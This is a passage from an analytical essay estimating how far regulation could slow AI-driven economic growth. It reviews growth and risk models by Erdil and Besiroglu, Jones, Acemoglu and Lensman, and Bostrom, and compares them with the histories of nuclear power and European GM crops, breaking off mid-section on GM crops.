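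The formula also assumes that every displaced worker can move freely into a reserved job. At $\rho=-1$, a factor of ten in the 100-fold rise comes from abundant AI, and the other factor of ten comes from putting ten times as many people on each remaining task. But the law often reserves work for licensed people only. If former accountants can't become nurses or judges, reserving a tenth of tasks limits the rise to tenfold, and reserving half limits it to twofold.

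The formula also holds technology, $A$, fixed, which may make restraint look stronger than it is. A country could keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals but still use AI to invent better tools for human judges and nurses. Output would then keep growing unless the law also restricted AI in research.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict on regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways for governments to slow AI's economic impact:

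- They could restrict large training runs or make them more expensive. Runs above about 10²⁷ operations need so much hardware that such rules should be enforceable for some time.
- They could prohibit AI from certain activities, such as court or hospital work without adequate human supervision.
- They could use intellectual property law to keep some data out of training, which would also make AI less profitable to develop.

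Only the second of these sets $f$ directly, since the other two limit development.

They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. One reason is that replacing labour with AI could raise output by several orders of magnitude, so governments that restrict it would face growing pressure to relent. National security adds to this pressure, because no government wants its rivals to have better AI. Enforcement also gets harder over time, as better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training a capable system. The human brain shows that general intelligence needs little energy or data in principle, so stopping every capable system might eventually require unprecedented surveillance. In their view, past attempts to restrict very productive technologies also seem to have failed.

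Their reasons are stronger for some of the three kinds of rule than for others. Cheap training helps someone who wants to build a forbidden model in secret, but it does little for a hospital that wants to replace its doctors, because an inspector can see who treats the patients. The economic pressure also applies to hospitals, and it rises as fewer tasks remain reserved for people. At $\rho=-1$, cutting the reserved share from 50% to 45% raises output by 23%, while cutting it from 10% to 5% quadruples it. But people in the reserved jobs would have both the motive and the money to defend the law, because in this model the products of automated tasks become almost free and nearly all the economy's income goes to those workers.

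Erdil and Besiroglu also take the opposing case seriously. Like Barnett, they think AI's need for huge amounts of computation makes it easier to regulate and that visible failures could scare governments into acting. When they discuss unreliable AI, they say a 25% unautomated share combined with strong complementarity ($\rho=-2$) could quite plausibly block explosive growth, although they regard both values as unfavourable assumptions. The table shows an eightfold rise for this combination. A law that reserved the same tasks for humans would have the same effect.

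They accept that regulation may delay AI's impact, but see no good reason to expect it to hold growth near historical rates for several decades. A law that delayed explosive growth from 2040 to 2055 would be consistent with their view. They put the overall odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Other estimates

Davidson's 2021 report gives regulation less separate attention, listing it as a possible bottleneck alongside raw material extraction, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. He put the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than 50%, but noted that he had spent very little time on the question. He gave explosive growth a probability of more than a third if AI can replace human workers, and more than 10% by 2100 when he included the chance that such AI never arrives.

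His main argument against a lasting bottleneck is that only one country needs to remove it. This is leakage on the scale of an economy, and it takes time. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 40% a year while the rest of the world did not grow, world growth would reach 30% only after about 12 years, when that country produced three quarters of the total. If it doubled its output every year, this would take three years. In either case, it would need chips, minerals and energy, and the countries that had restricted AI could refuse to sell them.

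Some economists expect slower growth. Erdil and Besiroglu trace the regulatory objection partly to the economist Benjamin Jones. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. The survey is weak evidence about restraint because the organisers showed respondents only twentieth-century growth data and didn't ask about explosive growth. People may also forecast slow growth because they have doubts about AI itself or haven't thought about it.

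Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives regulation a much larger role. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He attributes much of the probability beyond three years, and almost all of it beyond ten, to regulation, so he gives nearly even odds that regulation holds up AI's use in the economy for more than a decade.

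The ten-year median is based on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Early AI has spread faster. Alexander also expects regulators to resist for only a limited time. They have delayed Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years, and AI will need no official approval for some kinds of job. Success in those jobs would be evidence that helps it win approval in others.

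Alexander's view is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict. If regulation held AI back for 12 years and then stopped doing so, growth might be explosive afterwards, perhaps more so because AI would have kept improving in the meantime. Alexander's median estimate of the time from AGI to AI that surpasses top human geniuses in most fields is four years, so he expects AI to become superhuman before ordinary offices have fully adopted it.

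His forecast of the diffusion gap includes ordinary regulation, but a footnote makes it conditional on there being no international pause. Elsewhere he gives a 40% chance that the US and China agree on a well-designed pause before people lose the ability to stop AI.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The task model includes a law that reserves jobs for humans but does not represent why people passed it. In other growth models, a planner chooses how much AI to use by weighing its dangers against its productivity. Epoch AI's GATE also has a planner, but that planner considers only consumption.

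Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the simplest version. Using AI for $T$ years multiplies consumption per person by $e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate with AI. Humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. The planner chooses $T$ to maximise expected well-being:

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

Here $c_0$ is present consumption and $u$ converts consumption into well-being, with death counted as zero. One more year of AI brings extra growth $g$ and puts everyone's life at risk with probability $\delta$. The planner should stop when these balance, which happens when

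$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the US it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and yearly consumption per person is around $40,000. As people get richer, $v$ rises, since they have more to lose and less need for extra goods.

Jones sets $g$ at 10% and tries $\delta$ at 1%, so the planner continues until $v$ reaches 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At $\gamma=1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at $\gamma=2$ or above, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount.

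| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is already below the present value of life, so the planner shuts AI down at once whatever the value of $\gamma$. Even a rise from 1% to 1.5% cuts the 40 years in the first row to less than seven. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, but not which answer is right.

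All the growth and risk arrive at once in this version, so $T$ measures how intensively society uses AI, not calendar time. Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at adoption. For AI that brings 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is 35% with $\gamma$ close to 1, 4.9% with $\gamma=2$ and 1.9% with $\gamma=3$. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the last two figures rise to 29% and 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do, so medical progress makes a planner much less willing to hold AI back.

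Neither version allows the danger to fall while society waits. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added optional pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and the corrected results show that some delay is best for certain parameter values.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology. The technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals that it is, some sectors can't switch back. The planner maximises the expected value of output minus damage, discounted at a yearly rate $r$:

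$$E\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,(\text{output}-\text{damage})\,dt$$

If the two technologies suit all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

$$Q_N-Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{r-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the immediate gain, the new technology's output $Q_N$ minus the old one's $Q_O$. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would reveal this, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector is then stuck with it. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. The damage is $d$ times the new technology's output, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

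In their example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, a disaster occurs after 20 years on average, half of the sectors are unable to switch back to the old technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

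The condition explains why a better technology can spread more slowly. Damage grows along with the technology's power, and when $g_N$ is close to $r$, the distant future matters so much that a few years' delay makes little difference by comparison. With these numbers, faster growth moves the switch from about year 18 to year 9 in the safest sector, but from about year 43 to year 59 in the most dangerous one. If damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

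Two assumptions limit what this model implies for AI. The discount rate has to exceed the growth rate, so at a discount rate of 4% the model can't represent 30% growth. The model also assumes that the planner learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the probability of harm, even if hardly anyone uses the technology, and over 40 such years the estimate falls from 20% to about 3%. If people discover AI's dangers mainly by using it, they would learn much less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that experiments in a few sectors might then be worthwhile.

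Private firms adopt the technology faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. When the damage a firm bears is the square root of the total (a firm that causes damage worth four times its output bears damage worth twice its output), the condition above gives full adoption in about 31 and 40 years instead of 43 and 59. A tax equal to the expected damage that firms ignore would correct this. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can still improve the outcome by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. In the task model, such a ban would be a reserved share that later falls to zero.

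### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of output, and only for people who are alive now. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. In general, launching at once beats never launching if the risk of universal death is below

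$$1-\frac{q_0m_1}{q_1m_0}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are yearly death rates before and after, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life. With equal quality, the limit is $1-40/1400$, or 97%. It is so much higher than Jones's figures mainly because lives become 35 times as long instead of twice as long, and because the basic version treats every extra year as equally valuable.

Even with a high limit, delaying launch may be better, because safety research might reduce the risk. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, waiting another year reduces a person's chance of living to benefit by about 2.5%. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting is then worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk is a little under 20%. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting is barely worthwhile. Bostrom's own calculations usually give delays of less than ten years. The longest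 delays occur when safety progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify it.

He also distinguishes the time before AGI exists from a pause between its completion and its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after completion, when researchers can study the real system, so the best pause often comes then and lasts months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, reaching AGI sooner than by default would be best. On his assumptions, slowing development early, as a compute cap would, is therefore the wrong kind of restraint.

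Those assumptions leave out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but nothing from a delay. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this viewpoint all things considered, but regards it as one part of a fuller view.

### Why the best pace is not a forecast

A planner who wants the best outcome can stop AI as soon as the costs exceed the benefits. Jones explicitly sets aside how anyone could achieve a shutdown, and Bostrom notes that nobody fully controls the timing. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong: it could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. A forecast would need the probability of each of these outcomes, which the planner's problem does not include.

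People who agree on the facts still disagree about the best pace of AI development. In Jones's model, the poor should accept more risk than the rich because extra consumption is worth more to the poor. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than the young and healthy do. Whose preference prevails depends on who votes, who lobbies and which country builds the technology. According to another exchange about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, governments care relatively little about people in other countries, so real decisions reflect much narrower interests than the welfare of everyone alive.

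Companies' behaviour provides a rough check on Acemoglu and Lensman's example. Even the private firms in the example would wait years before adopting the new technology in any sector, but Alexander notes that AI has already spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way. Either firms think AI is much safer than the example assumes, or they expect others to bear nearly all the damage. In both cases, the planner's figure of 40 to 60 years would be a very poor prediction.

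These models are more useful for suggesting what would change the demand for restraint. Jones's results imply that demand should rise with incomes and with higher estimates of the danger, and that medical breakthroughs should reduce it. A forecaster could make the hazard rate of restraint depend on these factors, but would need other evidence to estimate how strongly political decisions respond to them.

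### Backlash caused by AI itself

None of these growth models lets job losses or accidents produce a political backlash. In the task model, displaced workers immediately find better-paid work in the reserved tasks, so nobody has a reason to protest. In Jones's model, an accident kills everyone, which leaves no one to react. Acemoglu and Lensman's model comes closest, because the planner abandons the technology wherever possible after a disaster. But the planner responds correctly and immediately to proof of harm, so the model leaves out public panic over a minor accident and legislative inaction after a major one.

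Alexander estimates, from judgment rather than a model, a 50% chance of a "warning shot" while people can still stop AI. A warning shot here means a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. He considers the possibility of such an event one reason the US and China might agree to pause.

The task formula can show what a model of backlash would add. Suppose AI takes over 5% of all tasks each year, and the yearly chance of a backlash is half the share already automated, so it is 10% once 20% of tasks are automated. If a backlash immediately freezes automation, there is a 50% chance of a freeze within about seven and a half years, by which time 37% of tasks are automated and, at $\rho=-1$, output has risen 2.5-fold. If AI instead takes over 10% of tasks a year, the chance of a freeze reaches 50% after about five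 years, with 53% of tasks automated and output up 4.5-fold.

A response lag changes the outcome far more than the speed of automation does by itself. If four years pass between the backlash and a binding law, the time Guest estimated for negotiating a treaty, the law in the slower case arrives with 57% of tasks automated and a 5.5-fold rise in output. In the faster case, it arrives with 93% automated, and the formula gives a rise of more than 180-fold. The link between automation and backlash in this example is invented, and the 180-fold figure relies on unlimited input. Even so, a four-year lag can make a law that would have prevented explosive growth arrive after most of that growth has happened.

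## Civil nuclear power: growth that stopped short of forecasts

Civil nuclear power provides some evidence, which growth models do not, on how long a backlash takes to become binding law and how much the law then achieves. In the mid-1970s, official forecasters expected reactors to make up about 40% of the world's generating capacity by 2000. Utilities built about a tenth of the nuclear capacity forecast. Lawsuits, protests and stricter safety rules held the industry back, but they coincided with an oil crisis, expensive credit and much slower growth in electricity use, so it is hard to determine how much each contributed to the shortfall.

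### Forecasts and outcomes

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that US nuclear capacity would be between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts (GW) in 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. A large reactor supplies about 1 GW. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gives later forecasts from the AEC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

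| Forecast | Expected in 2000 (GW) | Actual capacity as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US, AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 | 7–12% |
| US, AEC, December 1974 | 850–1,400 | 7–12% |
| World, AEC, December 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 9–15% |
| World, IAEA, most likely | 3,600 | 10% |
| World, IAEA, maximum | 5,300 | 7% |

US nuclear capacity in 2000 was 97.9 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. For world capacity, the table uses the end-of-2006 figure of 370 GW from *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007), so the table's world shares are probably slightly too high.

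The IAEA's maximum was in effect a conditional forecast. It assumed that utilities would choose power stations on cost alone and that every constraint specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. The "most likely" figure is about a third lower, which is roughly the allowance the forecasters made for licensing, public attitudes, financing and other obstacles. Goodman and Krymm admitted that they could not quantify several of these. To match the outcome, they would have had to cut the maximum by 93%.

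Forecasts over shorter periods were also unreliable. Between 1962 and 1970, the forecast of US capacity in 1980 rose from 40 to 150 GW, but actual capacity that year was 52 GW. In 1975, the AEC's successor cut the low forecast for 2000 from 850 to 625 GW, according to ORNL, a US government laboratory.

### Orders, construction and cancellations

EIA's yearly counts show how abruptly the American expansion ended. A construction permit allowed building to begin, so permits approximate construction starts.

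| Decade | Reactors ordered | Construction permits | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 1960s | 88 | 62 | 0 |
| 1970s | 156 | 107 | 59 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| 1990s | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only four in 1975. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They placed their last two orders of the century in 1978, and finished none of the reactors they ordered after 1973.

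Cancellations account for only a small part of the gap between forecast and outcome. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) puts all commercial orders up to 1982 at 246 GW. If utilities had completed all of them, the US would still have had less than a third of the AEC's lowest 1972 forecast. Utilities never ordered about 80% of the missing capacity, and there are no project records to explain why.

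### How restraint worked

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance to nuclear power from 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California. It describes how local opposition grew into national movements, and estimates that the countries that resisted gave up benefits worth $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.

Legal challenges then caused delays. In the Calvert Cliffs case, a federal court ordered the AEC to examine the environmental effects of nuclear plants more thoroughly, and the ruling applied to every unfinished plant. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* describes a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions that ended in May 1972. At the start of that year, 97 reactors were waiting for permits or licences. Utilities nevertheless ordered more reactors in 1972 than in any earlier year, and even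 more in 1973. The AEC issued 23 construction permits in 1974, equalling its 1968 record.

Changes to safety rules during construction probably did more damage. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, imposed stricter requirements. Builders had to revise designs and redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also stopped issuing operating licences for ten months, so some nearly ready plants could not start earning money.

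State governments could refuse a site. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had resolved what to do with used fuel. The law contributed to the cancellation of four planned reactors. By the end of 1982, state authorities across the country had blocked six reactors by denying them certificates, although sometimes because the state didn't need the electricity.

Some European countries held referendums on nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and the country has never produced nuclear power. Swedes voted for a gradual phase-out in 1980, but Sweden still runs reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany's government decided in 2011 to close its plants. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* dates the end of generation to 1990 in Italy and 2023 in Germany.

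### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

American reactor orders peaked more than five years before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and utilities had made 53 of their 124 cancellations before that year, so the accident can't explain the collapse in orders. It did raise the cost of reactors still under construction, about a third of the eventual US fleet according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. It may also have prevented a recovery in orders, but there is no way to test that.

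Each of the three accidents preceded a national decision to abandon nuclear power. Sweden held its referendum a year after Three Mile Island, Italy held its own the year after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident. All three countries already had opposition movements, so an accident could quickly shift the decision in their favour. The effect elsewhere was smaller. In 1996 the IAEA wrote that Chernobyl's immediate consequences affected "some countries", with restrictions on reactors of the same type and public opposition to other types.

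Fukushima lowered expectations for longer. The IAEA did not raise its long-term projections again until 2021, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. World nuclear generation fell after the accident but recovered to a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*.

### Why reactors became expensive

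Gielecki and Hewlett report construction costs for 75 American plants, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. Plants begun in 1966–67 cost $623 per kilowatt, and those begun in 1976–77 cost $2,132. Stricter rules explain some of this increase. But even the earliest plants cost twice their original estimates, and plants begun in 1974–75 cost nearly four times theirs. Utilities had moved to much larger reactors before they had enough experience with small ones, and the larger reactors did not bring the savings they expected.

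In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated the cost of electricity leaving the plant for 99 American reactors. They found that, after decades of cost overruns, some recent projections for new reactors were still far below the historical medians.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. Lovering and colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. Costs rose much faster in the US than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. Some American projects also went well in difficult years. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear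 Power Reactors*. Good management could evidently limit the damage from changing rules.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that these figures leave out interest, which grows with every year of delay. In France, interest added €23 billion to construction costs of €83 billion. They pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody had independently audited them. By their reading, costs in the other six countries had risen since the 1970s. Both groups accept that Three Mile Island raised American costs and that costs depend heavily on a country's institutions. They disagree mainly about whether reactors would have become expensive anyway.

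Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, come closest to measuring the effect of regulation. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the rise in the cost of a standard plant came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. To look for causes, they modelled one component, the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. Its direct cost per watt is

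$$C=\sum_i \frac{V_i}{Q}\left(f_i p_i+\frac{w_i}{v_i}\right)$$

where $V_i$ is the volume of each part of the structure, $Q$ is the plant's electrical output, $f_i$ is the fraction of the volume that a material fills and $p_i$ is its price. The last term is the cost of labour, which is the wage $w_i$ divided by $v_i$, the volume that a worker installs per hour. If inspections or missing tools halve $v_i$, labour costs double even though the design and wages stay the same.

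They attributed about 30% of the increase in the building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. About another 30% came from research and development, mainly the switch to a new design, and most of the rest came from worsening performance on site. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management and workflow.

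The 30% is only a rough guide to the effect of regulation. The containment building's direct costs are 3–4% of the cost of a plant, and the data begin after orders had collapsed. The estimate may also be too low, because safety rules indirectly caused some of the design changes and poor performance. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) notes that few studies divide responsibility for the overruns among particular parties.

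### Slower demand and expensive credit

For its 1983 study, EIA asked utilities or consulted regulators' decisions to find out why 100 reactors had been cancelled. Lower demand forecasts were a factor in about half of the cancellations. Utilities cited difficulty raising money for 44 reactors, regulation for 37, cheaper alternatives for 18 and state refusals for six. Many cancellations had several causes, and EIA found none caused by regulation alone. In a typical example from Power Magazine, Carolina Power & Light abandoned two reactors at Shearon Harris in 1981 because safety upgrades were costly and demand was weakening.

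Utilities also cancelled fossil-fuel plants in these years, but only 23 GW, compared with 110 GW of nuclear capacity. Weak demand affected both, so nuclear power must have had additional problems. One was regulation, and another was that reactors took longer to build and cost more up front, which made them a worse investment when interest rates were high and future demand was uncertain. Private utilities had also become more exposed to those rates by 1980, when they raised 53% of their capital from outside investors, up from 30% in 1965.

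EIA's figures can be used to estimate the effect of demand on total capacity. Before the oil crisis, forecasters expected electricity use in rich countries to keep growing by 7–8% a year, which would have multiplied it by 6.6 to 8.6 from 1972 to 2000. US generation grew only 2.2-fold, so growth at the expected rate would have made it three to four times larger than it was. The AEC's lowest 1972 forecast of nuclear capacity was 8.4 times too high. If nuclear power had kept its expected share of this smaller market, everything other than demand, including restraint, would account for only the remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.8.

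Because these factors multiply, their logarithms show how much of the shortfall each one explains. On this measure, slower demand explains between 52% and 65%. The true figure could be higher, because a country whose electricity use barely grows needs few new power stations of any kind. If nuclear power had instead kept its expected share of the growth in generation, slower demand would explain between 74% and 88%. This second calculation probably overstates the effect of slower demand, because reactors could also have replaced old oil-fired stations.

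### Countries with less restraint

France faced the same oil crisis as the US and kept building. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing*, its 59 reactors produced 76% of its electricity in 2000. A committed government could therefore expand nuclear power despite slower demand and expensive credit. French costs are disputed, however, so the case doesn't show that expansion was cheap. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* describes them as fairly stable, while Koomey and colleagues argue that the official figures hide a significant rise.

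South Korea's programme suggests that organisation matters as much as lenient rules. A single utility designs, builds, owns and operates the reactors, and the country began by importing large foreign models instead of developing its own. If its unaudited cost figures are correct, repeated construction under stable management reduced costs, which rarely happened in the US. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose as American companies built more plants, even within each of four standard designs.

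China has 64 reactors and is building another 37, by far the largest construction programme of any country. Yet nuclear power supplies only about 5% of its electricity. In 2025 China added 2.5 GW of nuclear capacity, compared with about 275 GW of solar in the first 11 months. Local protest and independent courts have little power to block projects in China, so nuclear power's small share is evidence that cost and construction time limit it even without much restraint.

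The IAEA once forecast that the Soviet Union and other centrally planned economies, excluding China, would have 640 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, more than the whole world had in 2006. Courts and voters could do little to stop reactors in these countries before the late 1980s, so other causes must explain much of the shortfall.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Governments and companies have recently become more interested in nuclear power. In 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law, although three Belgian reactors closed that year. Data centres are one reason for this interest. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart. World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* quotes an IAEA economist who cites demand from technology companies and the willingness of development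 banks, including the World Bank, to consider nuclear projects again.

The IAEA has raised its projections five years in a row. Its high estimate for 2050 is about 990 GW, little more than a quarter of what it once expected for 2000. Even that would require 26 GW of new capacity a year, compared with a recent average of 5.9 GW.

Construction has changed much less than policy. World capacity was 420 GW at the end of 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and reactor closures that year offset the new capacity. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts 11 construction starts in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. The association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* lists five reactors as joining the grid in 2026, all of them Chinese. Lifting a restriction does not immediately restore an industry that has lost its suppliers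 and skilled workers, so it would be too optimistic to forecast that Western construction would resume at its old rate as soon as the politics changed.

### Timing, reach and the share due to restraint

The response lag depends on what counts as binding. The first US commercial nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957. About seven years after that date, opponents stopped a single project, and after 13 years they helped bring about a national licensing halt. Austria decided not to use nuclear power at all 21 years after Shippingport reached full power. Counting from the first nuclear electricity in 1951 would add six years to each figure.

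US capacity in 2000 was 7–12% of the 1972 forecast, and world capacity was about 10% of the IAEA's most likely forecast. After 1979, no American reactor began construction until 2009.

Restraint varied by country. Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan have stopped generating nuclear power, though not all for the same reasons. More than 30 countries still have working reactors, compared with 30 that generated nuclear power in 2000. Construction moved elsewhere, and 94% of the reactors started worldwide over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

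The share of the shortfall due to restraint also varies. In Austria, restraint explains nearly all of it, because voters kept the finished plant closed. In the US, a reasonable range is 5–50%, on the same logarithmic measure as before. The upper end counts every cause except slower demand as restraint, including bad management and high interest rates. The lower end uses the higher estimates of demand's effect and attributes only 30% of the remainder to restraint, in line with the containment study.

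The cancelled reactors provide a middle estimate. Utilities cited regulation or state refusal for at most 43 of the first 100 cancellations. Completing those 43 reactors would have raised US capacity in 2000 from 98 GW to about 145 GW, closing 18% of the shortfall. This estimate includes some reactors that weak demand would have stopped anyway, and omits any that utilities never ordered because they feared regulation. Even the highest estimate puts US capacity without restraint at only about 280 GW, a third of the AEC's lowest 1972 forecast.

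## Genetically modified crops in Europe: regional refusal with global adoption

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants into which scientists have inserted genes, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. American farmers began planting the main varieties in 1996, but most European farmers never have. The effect of restraint is easier to estimate for GM crops than for nuclear power, because farmers in North and South America adopted the technology while Europe refused it, so a worldwide lack of demand can't explain the refusal.

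### Planted area

| Year | World GM area (million hectares) | EU GM area (hectares) | EU share of world area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.7 | 0 | 0% |
| 2018 | 191.7 | 120,990 | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 210.7 | 70,317 | 0.03% |
| 2025 | 216.0 | about 70,000 | 0.03% |

The figures up to 2018 come from Ichim (2020), *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, and the later world figures from AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The EU area for 2024 comes from Messéan, Devos and colleagues (2026), *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, and the estimate for 2025 from Guerrero (2025), *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*. Counts of the world area differ by several million hectares. Global adoption is also concentrated in a few countries and crops. Inf’OGM, a French news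 site critical of GM crops, notes that four countries have 85% of the area and four crops make up 99% of it.

Where farmers could buy the seed freely, they adopted it quickly. According to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, weedkiller-tolerant varieties rose from 17% of American soybean area in 1997 to 68% in 2001. USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026) reports a GM share of 95% for soybeans and 92% for maize.

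European farmers would not necessarily have matched the American share. The only GM crop they are allowed to plant is MON 810, a maize that kills corn borers, and it is worth its higher price only where corn borers are common. In 2018 it covered 35% of the maize area in Spain and 6% in Portugal, according to ISAAA's *Long-term Adoption of GM Maize in Spain and Portugal* (2019). The EU has roughly 10 million hectares of maize, based on a USDA report quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2021) that gives 102,000 hectares as 1% of the total. At Spain's share, EU farmers would plant about 3.6 million hectares of GM maize, and at the American share about 9.4 million.

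Romania allows a rare comparison of soybean farming before and after EU rules applied. Its farmers began growing weedkiller-tolerant soybeans in 1999, and their average yields rose by more than 30%, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015). By 2006 these varieties covered 68% of the country's soybean area, the same share that American farmers had reached five years after the seeds went on sale. When Romania joined the EU in 2007, farmers had to stop growing the soybeans because the EU had not approved them for cultivation.

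### Food scares and the moratorium

GM crops reached Europe during a food safety crisis. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people. The first American soybean harvest to include GM varieties arrived later that year. About 2% of it was GM, and European retailers asked exporters to keep those beans separate. Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops*, argue that BSE damaged trust in scientific advice generally and that GM crops suffered for it. Most of these researchers work for seed companies, but the timing supports their argument. In 1998 and 1999 several British supermarket chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

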